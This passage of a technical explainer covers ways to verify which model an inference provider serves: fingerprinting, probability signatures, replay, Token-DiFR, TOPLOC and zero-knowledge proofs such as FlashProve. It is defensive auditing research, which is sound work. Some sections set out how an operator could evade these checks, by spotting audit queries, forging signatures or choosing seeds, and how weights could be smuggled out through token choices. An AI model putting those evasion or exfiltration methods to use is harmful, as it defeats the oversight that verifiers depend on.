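The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months. They found, for example, 11 likely changes at the provider Chutes and 9 at Fireworks. The method can't distinguish a new model from new software or different chips. It detects only changes, so it would miss a service that had been running the wrong model since the first day. It also works only where the service returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, 23 percent of reachable endpoints did.

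### Prompt sets that separate model families

A customer who suspects a swap can use LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool, to check which model is answering. It sends prompts that different models answer differently, then finds the closest match in a library of known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used LLMmap to test three unofficial resellers of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 matched the wrong model and 3 more matched the right one only loosely. This matters for science because 187 research papers had used resellers of this kind.

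To calibrate the tool, the researchers set up three honest and three dishonest endpoints. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of model swaps. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent. At a 3 percent false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one flag on average, so chance can't explain the 11 flags.

The model name that LLMmap returns is less reliable, because the tool has to pick something from its library. It matched two resellers' "GPT-5" most closely to GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, but at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, whereas no official service was more than about 20 from its own reference. This is good evidence that the resellers weren't serving GPT-5, but rather weak evidence that they were serving GLM-4-9B.

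*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a cheaper test. It sends five prompts 50 times each, with only a limited set of answers allowed for each prompt, and compares the pattern of answers with what the claimed model would produce. The paper's benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families.

### Signatures in the output probabilities

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found a way to identify a model from a single token's worth of probabilities. Just before the end of its computation, a typical model rescales its internal state to a fixed length. Leaving out some constants, it then computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as

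scores = W(γ ⊙ x + β)

where x is the rescaled state, with length 1, γ and β are short lists of learned numbers, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and W is a large matrix of weights. All possible values of x lie on a sphere. Multiplying by γ and W stretches and rotates the sphere, so all of the model's possible scores lie on one particular high-dimensional ellipse. Another model has a different ellipse.

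To check an answer, the verifier recovers the scores from the probabilities, reverses the formula and sees whether x has length 1. In tests with four open models, the model that produced the answer always gave the length closest to 1, by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished the final version of one model from the checkpoint saved just before it.

An outsider would struggle to forge the signature. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that working out the ellipse for a model with 70 billion weights would take 33.6 million samples, costing over $16 million, and then thousands of years of computing with the methods they tried. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) describes a related signature in how the model ranks tokens, which changes completely if the weights change at all, and proves a stronger hardness result. It also notes that nobody has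 settled, for either signature, whether someone could forge individual outputs without recovering the signature itself.

This protection does not stop the example operator from forging the signature, because the operator owns M and therefore knows its ellipse. It could take a cheap model's answer and adjust the accompanying probabilities until they fit the ellipse. The check also uses only γ, β and W, which are at the end of the model, so an operator could fine-tune every earlier layer without changing the signature. The technique suits a dispute in which an outsider falsely attributes a harmful answer to M. Finlayson and colleagues propose that providers deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party for such cases.

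The five tests make different demands on the service and the verifier:

| Test | What the service returns | What the verifier needs | Size of one test | Measured reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Reference answers from M | 250 answers | 5% false alarms; misses a typical alteration 23% of the time |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text | M itself, to generate and score answers | 100 answers | 6–9% false alarms on a different chip; misses most 8-bit copies |
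| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the top tokens | Earlier readings from the same service | 10 single tokens | AUC 0.915 on small changes |
| LLMmap | Text | A library of known models' answers | A fixed set of prompts | 3% false alarms, 5% misses |
| Ellipse signature | Probabilities for thousands of tokens | The end of M (W, γ and β) | 1 token | True source closest in every comparison |

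### The Kimi K2 comparison

After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K2, many companies began to serve it, and customers complained that some versions handled tool calls badly. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run an outside program, such as a web search. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Moonshot compared vendors with a reference, using coarse statistics on tool calling, and found that some reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity.

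Those figures are less damning than they look, because even a faithful copy would not score perfectly. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and, in its later version, compares the requests on which the vendor's model and Moonshot's own service made a tool call. The F1 score combines the share of the vendor's calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the vendor reproduced. When Moonshot ran its own service repeatedly, it averaged only 76 percent for one version of K2 and 84 percent for another, because the model's answers vary randomly between runs. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 73 percent for the first version and 80 percent for the second. In November 2025, two vendors of the first version scored too low, at 68 and 72 percent, as did two vendors of the second, at 51 and 70 percent.

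A low score doesn't mean that the vendor used other weights. An engineer ran the published weights on vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and got 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the gap to three faults in the surrounding software. In one, the program left out the marker that prompts the model to begin its reply. In another, it discarded valid tool calls because their labels had a slightly unexpected format. After the faults were fixed, the same model scored 84 percent.

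Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* similarly attributes a significant portion of the complaints to wrong sampling settings. The company's newer set of six tests checks that a vendor enforces the right settings before measuring the model's abilities. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

### From matching outputs to the same model

Software faults, sampling settings, compression and a missing space can all make M look like a different model. *API-TAIL* argues that an audit which compares a service with just one reference set-up will flag such legitimate choices as substitution. A verifier can avoid this by accepting every set-up that the parties consider honest, as Gao and colleagues did with two levels of precision. But each extra set-up accepted makes it easier for a dishonest operator to escape detection, so a detailed model specification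 helps even a verifier who never sees the weights.

When few operators cheat, a large share of flags can be wrong even if the test's error rates are low. If one operator in 100 cheats, a verifier that tests 10,000 operators with LLMmap's error rates would catch 95 of the 100 cheats and wrongly flag 297 honest operators. Only about a quarter of its flags would be correct, so a flag should lead to a second, different test before anyone makes an accusation.

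A pass covers only the kinds of prompt that the verifier sent. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming tasks and general instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the resellers' services scored about 37 percent on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service. The cause is unknown, but a customer who relied on the fingerprint would have accepted a service that got most of the medical questions wrong.

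Partial substitution is even harder to detect. If the operator sends a fraction q of requests to another model, the distance measured in Model Equality Testing is multiplied by q². The random noise in that measurement is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the verifier needs about 1/q² times as many. If 250 answers are enough to detect a complete swap, detecting a 10 percent swap takes about 25,000, and a swap of one answer in a thousand takes about 250 million. Finding a single server running another model among the example cluster's 12,500 would take about 39 billion answers with this test.

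These tests need many queries largely because they average the few bad answers with the many good ones. *API-TAIL* instead computes the probability of each returned text under M and examines the extreme values. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* estimates how much information each answer provides and sets the number of queries accordingly. It can also estimate the share of replaced traffic, but only if the substitute is already in its library. Tests in which both sides share the random seed reduce the number of queries much further, because the seed nearly determines each honest answer.

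### When the operator recognises the test

Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could recognise the verifier's queries and answer only those with M. Several of the tests above make this easy, because hardly any customers send the letter "x" every hour or ask the same five questions 50 times. The operator could also recognise the verifier's account or payment details. According to Zhu and colleagues, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) showed that providers can evade audits by spotting benchmark questions, mixing in the substitute at random or serving a compressed model. The verifier also can't tell from the answers where the computation took place, so the example operator could forward the verifier's prompts to a different data centre that does run M.

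In response, the verifier can make its queries look ordinary by sending each prompt once, drawing the prompts from real conversations, and spreading them over accounts that ordinary customers opened. The rank-based test fits this approach, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it against an operator that knows the method and might send M only the prompts likely to produce unusual scores. Style is a poor fallback, since *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that style-based audits often hold up badly against realistic substitution.

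Tests should also run at unpredictable times. Chauvin and colleagues mention that a provider might switch to a lighter model at peak times. If the example operator does this for two hours a day, a test at a fixed hour outside that window will never catch it. Thirty tests at random times would have a 93 percent chance of hitting the window at least once. If each test that hits it detects the swap 77 percent of the time, the chance of catching the swap is 86 percent. But with a 5 percent false alarm rate per test, thirty tests would also flag an honest operator at least once 79 percent of the time. Cutting that to 3 percent requires a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per test, so each test would need more answers.

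If a company uses M only for its own research, the verifier cannot hide its queries among those of public customers, and any question from outside stands out. The verifier would do better to examine answers that the operator has already given to its own users. If the operator must commit to each answer as it produces it, and the verifier chooses which ones to examine only afterwards, the operator cannot know in advance which answers will be checked.

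## Recomputing a random sample of the work

Once the operator has committed to its answers, the verifier can pick some at random and recompute them, a check known as replay. The verifier needs the committed weights, the prompt, the recorded answer and the rest of the model specification, including the random seed. If M would not have produced the recorded answer from the same inputs, the record is false. But even an honest answer often doesn't match the recomputed one exactly.

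### Why honest answers differ

Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model computes huge numbers of such sums, and a chip splits each sum among many small processing units.

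The rounding in one user's answer depends on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that this matters more than the unpredictable order in which the chip's units finish, which people often blame, because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives identical bits every time.

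Most rounding errors have no visible effect, because the most likely token usually leads by a wide margin. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that at about 1 percent of positions, the two leading tokens are within roughly 10 percent of each other in probability. Moving a model from one type of Nvidia chip to another typically changed the ratio between the two probabilities by about 6 percent, which is enough to reverse the order of some of these pairs. Every later token depends on the one that changed, so the answers from the two chips then diverge.

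Across three types of chip, between 31 and 100 percent of test problems produced different text, depending on the model and the benchmark. This happened even with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token rather than a random one. The text can also vary without a change of chip. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. More precise arithmetic helps, but Cooper and colleagues calculate that each tenfold cut in rounding error makes swaps only ten times rarer, so it never eliminates them.

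Some differences come from the prompt rather than the arithmetic. The standard template for Llama 3.2 puts the current date into the system prompt. When Cooper and colleagues let their tests run past midnight, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6 percent of problems to diverge. A verifier therefore has to recompute each answer using the date in the original prompt.

### Making the replay exact

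One remedy is to fix the order of addition in the software. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels (the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip) whose sums don't depend on the batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that they reduce throughput by about 20 percent, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for similar kernels in its V4 model. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a method that uses slow, repeatable software only where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. The method restored identical answers under greedy decoding while rechecking 19 percent of steps for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 percent for Qwen2.5 14B.

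Those methods give matching results only on the same type of chip, and a verifier may not have the type the operator uses. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that give matching results on different types. The kernels avoid the chip's tensor cores, fast matrix units whose undocumented rounding changes from one generation to the next, and add numbers in a fixed order on its ordinary arithmetic units. The results of the main matrix multiplications were identical to the last bit on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100. Whole answers matched on all three chips for 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the answer to one problem differed because the attention part of the model still used ordinary kernels.

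The new kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method for reducing differences between chips. But the tensor cores are the H100's main advantage, so an operator probably wouldn't want to serve customers without them.

Cankaya leaves the operator's software alone and instead records everything that affects the rounding:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the precision served;
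- how the operator splits the model across chips;
- the version of every piece of software, including custom kernels;
- the number of requests in each batch.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. With all five fixed, ordinary software repeated its results exactly for nearly every model that Cankaya tested. The exceptions used certain kernels for unpacking low-precision weights, in which the units add their results in whatever order they finish.

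The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared in an attention block processing 4,000 tokens. It doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, the type that most frontier developers use, but Cankaya expects that adding them will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

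Imitating the chips is slow, but recomputing only a sample limits the work. Cankaya estimates the processing needed for 3,200 requests averaging 6,000 tokens, with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The arithmetic alone would keep about three server processors busy for a day, and the overhead of imitation would raise that to thirty or more.

Exact replay can also reveal undeclared work through rounding errors. If an operator slipped extra requests into M's batches, the larger batches would usually change the rounding in the declared answers. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size made no difference when the model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, and some neighbouring batch sizes gave the same bits when it was generating answers. Kernels whose rounding doesn't depend on batch size remove this evidence altogether. An agreement might therefore require operators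 to use kernels whose rounding varies with batch size and to keep records.

### Measuring the gap with Token-DiFR

If the records are incomplete or the chips differ, the verifier has to judge whether a mismatch is small enough to come from rounding. Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' main test, makes this easier by removing the deliberate randomness from the comparison.

At each position, the model computes a score ℓ for every possible token. Many programs, including vLLM, then add random noise g to each score and choose the token with the highest total:

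z = ℓ + T × g

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A pseudorandom generator supplies the noise, so anyone with the same seed gets the same noise.

The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole recorded answer into M, which gives the scores at every position in one pass. It adds the noise from the shared seed and finds the token that M should have chosen. The test then measures

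gap = z(expected token) − z(recorded token)

If the tokens match, the gap is zero. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens, capping very large ones so that a few extreme values don't dominate. Reading a finished answer is typically three to five times as fast as writing it, because the chip can work on all the tokens at once. One swapped token doesn't spoil the comparison of later tokens, because the verifier always continues from the recorded text.

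Suppose that T is 1 and the model is choosing among three words:

| Token | Score ℓ | Noise g | Total z |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5.00 | 0.10 | 5.10 |
| dog | 4.20 | 0.88 | 5.08 |
| fox | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

The verifier expects "cat". If the operator recorded "dog", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it recorded "fox", the gap is 2.60, which is much harder to explain. In a 100-token answer with one gap of each size and 98 matches, the average gap is 0.026. For Llama 3.1 8B, Karvonen and colleagues measured averages below 0.005 in honest set-ups and about 0.04 for a 4-bit copy. An average of 0.026 would look suspicious, but 100 tokens are too few to be sure.

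In most of the honest set-ups, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The 4-bit copies still matched 92 or 93 percent of the time, so a single token provides little evidence. With 300 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the test separated honest output from a 4-bit copy's with an AUC of 0.9993. When only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1 percent were considered, the AUC fell to 0.977, and it took 1,000 tokens to reach 1.0.

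The test is weaker when the verifier has to accept several types of chip and ways of splitting the model, because an honest operator's answers then vary more. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, Token-DiFR couldn't detect Qwen3-30B-A3B running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in such a mixed setting, even with 10,000 tokens. It detected the same change within a few thousand tokens when the hardware and software matched.

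The choice of software can affect the gap more than the choice of chip can. An unmodified copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B running on Hugging Face's software had an average gap of 0.06 from the vLLM reference, compared with 0.05 for a 4-bit copy running on vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model and argued that the user should decide whether such a difference is acceptable. Parties to a treaty would have to settle this in the model specification, or an operator could run a cheaper model and blame the gap on its software.

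Fixing the seed makes the test hard to cheat. Without a seed, the verifier can still check how improbable the recorded tokens are, on average, under M. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its average matched M's. Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model. However, the operator must not be able to choose the seed after seeing the results, because it could try many seeds and keep one that fits the answer it wants to give.

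Greedy decoding adds no random noise, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the test on a public service. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tried it on five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about half a million tokens from each. Groq's output was close to the full-precision model's, and SiliconFlow's was close to an 8-bit copy's, as each had advertised. Output from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass this test by running the right model only for greedy requests, so ordinary answers still need to be checked.

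### Comparing internal activity

The verifier needs less text if the operator also records part of M's internal activity. In Activation-DiFR, the second test from Karvonen and colleagues, the operator takes the thousands of numbers in the model's internal state at a token and multiplies them by a random matrix that both sides know, which gives a list of perhaps eight numbers. The verifier repeats the calculation and measures the distance between the two lists. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a short list is enough to show that the full states differ. With two tokens, the test detected a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999.

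An earlier method keeps the largest values instead. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found in *TOPLOC* that rounding mostly disturbs small values and leaves large ones nearly unchanged. For every 32 new tokens, their method fits a polynomial through the positions and sizes of the 128 largest values in the final internal state. Storing the polynomial's coefficients takes 2 bytes per value instead of 6, so the whole record is 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the state and checks that the values roughly agree.

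Ong and colleagues reported no false alarms and no misses when they changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and honest runs passed on different chips. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold doesn't catch subtler changes such as quantization. They therefore fitted a separate threshold for each model before comparing the two methods. The table shows how many bytes per token each method needed to detect an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999. (The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and storing it at lower precision saves memory.)

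| Model and chips | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, operator and verifier both on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, operator on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Neither method shows that M generated the text. The operator could generate the answer with a model that uses less compute, then run the finished answer through M and record the internal activity. The verifier would also run the answer through M and get a perfect match, even if M would never have generated it. Karvonen and colleagues reply that this removes most of the incentive to cheat, since the operator has to run M anyway. But processing finished text takes several times less compute than generating it, so the operator still saves some. An operator that wants to hide a banned model may not care how much compute it uses. Token-DiFR prevents this kind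 of cheating because each recorded token has to match, or very nearly match, the one that M would have produced with the seed.

### Information hidden in the remaining variation

Even a little freedom to choose tokens gives the operator, or an intruder on its servers, a covert channel. A choice between two acceptable tokens can encode one bit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how much data a thief could smuggle out in ordinary answers this way. When a separate server replays the generation with the same seed, most positions have only one acceptable token.

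For Qwen3-30B-A3B, their check limited the information that could leak to less than 0.5 percent of what the traffic could otherwise carry, while flagging under 1 percent of honest output. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model, the size of M, would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. The limit doesn't apply if the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, because replay would produce the same text. Cankaya argues that statistical checks can only reduce how much information leaks through rounding differences, whereas exact replay leaves no such differences to hide it in.

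### How much to replay

Suppose that the verifier replays a randomly chosen fraction f of the answers in the log, and that the operator has falsified n of them. Each false answer escapes the sample with probability 1 − f, so all n escape with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 0.1 percent, the verifier has a 63 percent chance of catching an operator that gives 1,000 false answers, and a more than 99.99 percent chance of catching one that gives 10,000. Like the earlier sampling formula, this one is correct only if a replay always detects a false answer.

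The size of the replay facility determines f:

f = facility's share of the computing power ÷ cost of a replay relative to the original

A facility with 1 percent of the example cluster's power, or 1,000 chips, could replay 1 percent of the answers if each replay took as much computation as the original. If the verifier's chips run the operator's software badly, a replay might take ten times as much, which would reduce f to 0.1 percent. On suitable chips, Token-DiFR can take less computation than the original because it processes existing answers instead of generating them. If it takes a third as much, f rises to 3 percent, and 100 false answers are enough for a 95 percent chance of detection.

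Suppose that each of the 12,500 example servers answers 100,000 requests a day, and that one server runs another model but logs its answers as M's. If the fraction of requests replayed, f, is 0.1 percent, the verifier has a 63 percent chance of sampling at least one false answer from the first quarter of an hour, and will almost certainly sample one from the first two and a half hours. This requires the facility to perform 1.25 million replays a day, far more than the 3,200 checks discussed earlier, which had only a 23 percent chance of catching the same swap.

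Running this many replays also produces many false alarms. If each replay wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, an honest operator gets about 12,500 flags a day. The dishonest server would add about 100, less than the ordinary daily variation. Counting the flags for each server would expose the dishonest one, since an honest server gets about one a day. But the operator writes the log, so it could spread the false answers across all the servers' records unless devices on the cables record where each answer came from.

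A second, exact replay of the flagged answers would separate the two cases. Cankaya estimates that imitating the operator's chips for 12,600 answers a day would take about 120 server processors, if M uses 100 billion weights per token and the program can handle M's architecture. The operator would have to keep the detailed records for every answer, because it can't know which ones the first test will flag.

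The formula also counts every false answer equally, regardless of how much computation it covers. A thousand false answers of 600 tokens each are of little use to most cheats, but a thousand log entries could hide a large project if each could cover a week of work on a whole server. An agreement therefore needs to limit how much computation one entry may cover.

### Whose machines do the replay

A verifier who builds the replay facility knows what it computes. The verifier can confirm that the weights match M's commitment, read the inference code and see that nothing else produced the answer. The same access exposes the operator's most valuable secrets: M's weights, the methods in the inference code and users' private prompts. A dishonest verifier could design the machines to copy them.

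The operator can reduce this risk by sealing the facility and letting out only the results. How well this works depends on what the operator wants to protect. If a hidden channel leaks 1,000 bits a second, copying M's terabyte takes about 250 years, but copying 100 kilobytes of code that describes a new training method takes 13 minutes. The results can also carry secrets. If the facility reports one pass-or-fail bit for each of 1.25 million replays a day, a dishonest facility could encode up to 156 kilobytes a day in those bits, although the operator might notice false failures. Releasing only one total a day would be safer.

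If the operator supplies the machines, it can keep its secrets, but the verifier can no longer be sure what the machines do. A rigged machine could return the recorded answer from its memory. The verifier would need to make sure that the machine starts empty and receives only data with known commitments, namely the weights, the code, the prompt and the seed, and would need to limit the size of each. Inference code takes up megabytes and a useful second model takes up gigabytes, so a size limit makes it hard to pass off a second model as code. These limits would not catch a model hidden in the hardware, but the verifier could make hiding one more difficult by choosing the replay machine at random from the operator's servers.

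This arrangement can show that an answer follows from a particular committed file, which is most of what the verifier wants to know, but it can't show what the file or the code contains. Whether limits on size and computing time can rule out training is a separate question.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called AFTUNE for customers of a cloud provider. The replay runs at the provider's site inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that supports attestation. An enclave is usually too small for a whole large model, so AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of neighbouring layers. While the model runs on ordinary chips, the provider records the internal state at the edges of each block and sends the customer hashes of those states.

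The customer later picks some blocks at random. For each one, the enclave loads the recorded states and that block's weights, checks them against the hashes and repeats the calculation. It reports to the customer only whether the results agree within a tolerance for rounding. If M's terabyte of weights were divided equally among 100 layers, a block of four layers would take up 40 gigabytes.

Recomputing less also makes each check less likely to catch a violation. If the operator tampered with only one of M's 25 blocks, checking one random block for a given answer would miss it 96 percent of the time, so the customer has to check many blocks or many answers. Jin and colleagues also assume that nobody can break into the enclave, which is a much safer assumption for a cloud customer than for a government whose rival physically holds the processor. A cryptographic proof would avoid that assumption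 by letting the verifier check the answer without repeating the computation.

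## Cryptographic proof of which model answered

The operator sends a cryptographic proof with the answer, and the verifier checks it against the commitment on an ordinary processor. The verifier needs neither a copy of M nor a trusted machine to run it on. A false statement has a negligible chance of passing. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, because the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which introduced FlashProve, uses the term "provable inference" for this approach.

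The operator goes through four steps:

1. It converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs exact relations and ordinary chips round their results.
2. It publishes a commitment to the converted weights.
3. It runs the model on the prompt and keeps the intermediate values.
4. It proves that those values satisfy all the equations that lead from the prompt and the committed weights to the answer.

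The plain hash tree described earlier isn't enough for this commitment, because random checks can easily miss a small change. Many systems expand the weights with an error-correcting code before hashing them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a code that doubles the length. With this kind of code, two different inputs differ in at least half of their encoded values, so forty random spot checks would miss a change only about once in a trillion times.

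### Checking a matrix multiplication

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. Suppose the weights are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the operator claims the sum of products is 33. The verifier could check this by hand, but a real sum has thousands of terms and the weights are secret. The sum-check protocol repeatedly replaces the sum with a new sum that has half as many terms, until a single product is left.

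The operator splits each list in half and draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its partner in the second. At position a along these lines, the weights are 1 + a and 3 + 2a, and the inputs are 1 + 2a and 2 + 2a. Setting a to 0 gives the first halves and setting it to 1 gives the second halves. The operator sends the verifier the sum of products as a formula:

g(a) = (1 + a)(1 + 2a) + (3 + 2a)(2 + 2a) = 7 + 13a + 6a²

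The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 7 + 26 = 33 and then picks a random value, say a = 2. Since g(2) = 57, the operator now has to show that the sum of products for the shorter lists at a = 2 is 57.

| | First half (a = 0) | Second half (a = 1) | At a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1, 3 | 2, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Inputs | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 |

The second round works the same way. The operator sends h(b) = (3 + 4b)(5 + b) = 15 + 23b + 4b², and the verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 15 + 42 = 57. If the verifier picks b = 3, the lists shrink to one weight, 15, and one input, 8, whose product should be h(3) = 120. The operator then opens its commitment only enough to show that the committed weights shrink to 15 at these two random values.

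An operator that claimed 34 instead of 33 would have to send a false formula to pass the first check. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of a. If the verifier picks one of about 2⁶⁴ values at random, the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong result at that value, and the operator has to defend a new false claim in the next round. The last claim then conflicts with the commitment.

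A sum of 16,384 terms takes 14 rounds. Real systems keep the numbers small by working with remainders after division by a large prime. They also compute each "random" value by hashing everything the operator has sent so far, so the two sides don't need to exchange messages.

### Why softmax costs more

Proving a matrix multiplication takes little computation for its size. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the computation needed for the proof grows with the size of the matrices, not with the number of multiplications. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the matrices contain only 34 million numbers.

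Softmax, the step that turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1, needs exponentials and division, which are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. Provers instead commit to a table of correct input and output pairs and prove that every pair they used appears in it. Each number that passes through softmax needs its own lookup, so a step that a chip runs quickly can take up much of the proof. For one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups across all steps.

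### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and released it on November 2, 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The main measurements below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

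| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| One-time commitment | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed, one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead | About 72 to 94 times ordinary inference |

FlashProve reaches this speed partly because its work grows with the 17 billion weights in use rather than with all 400 billion. It also proves requests in groups after the model has answered them. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports only 17 tokens a second for a single request, but 111 for a group of 24. The group takes nearly four minutes to prove, which would annoy a customer who wanted proof with every answer but hardly matters to an auditor.

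If the commitment time grows with the number of weights, the example operator would need about an hour and a half to commit to M. If M uses 100 billion weights per token, one H100 might prove about 18 of its tokens a second.

The speed figure counts the tokens the model processes, but a proof need not check the model's choice of each one. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default setting checks one token per proof, testing whether the token after the text is the one the model ranks highest. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but applies a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the operator cut short as a shorter reply. Solberg has an interest in this comparison, having built a competing system that covers both sampling and the end of the reply.

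### Seventy-two times what?

Sources differ on the baseline for FlashProve's overhead. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve was compared with vLLM serving the same model at 8-bit precision on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long across all runs and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes the baseline as running the model normally. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent proposal despite its name, gives the overhead as 71 to 93 times the prefill time, the time a server takes to read text rather than write it.

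The speeds fit Song's description better. If 111 tokens a second is one seventy-second of the ordinary speed, one H100 ordinarily handles about 8,000 tokens a second, which is plausible for reading but high for writing. Since a server typically reads three to five times as fast as it writes, the same proof might take only 14 to 24 times as long as generating the text, so the overhead would be lower for an operator that mostly writes long answers.

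Overheads from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times for Sable, but the baseline is a serving program written for Sable's own whole-number arithmetic. Some published ratios also don't match their own timings. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog's review of the field, found a paper that reported an overhead of about 1,000 times, although its timings (0.008 seconds to compute and 0.6 seconds to prove) gave a ratio of 75.

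### Progress since 2024

Times per token are easier to compare, although hardware and security settings still differ. The first four rows below come from a table in a survey by Xia and colleagues.

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 0.39 s | One A100 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 0.68 s | Server processor |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.34–0.47 s | Server processor |
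| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 0.019 s | One H100 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 0.023 s | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion weights in use | 0.009 s | One H100 |

zkLLM proved a single pass over a 2,048-token text in 803 seconds. Per weight in use, FlashProve takes about a fiftieth of the time, though some of that gain comes from a faster chip. The gain is much larger on Maverick itself. According to Constantin, the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, which FlashProve now handles in about nine seconds.

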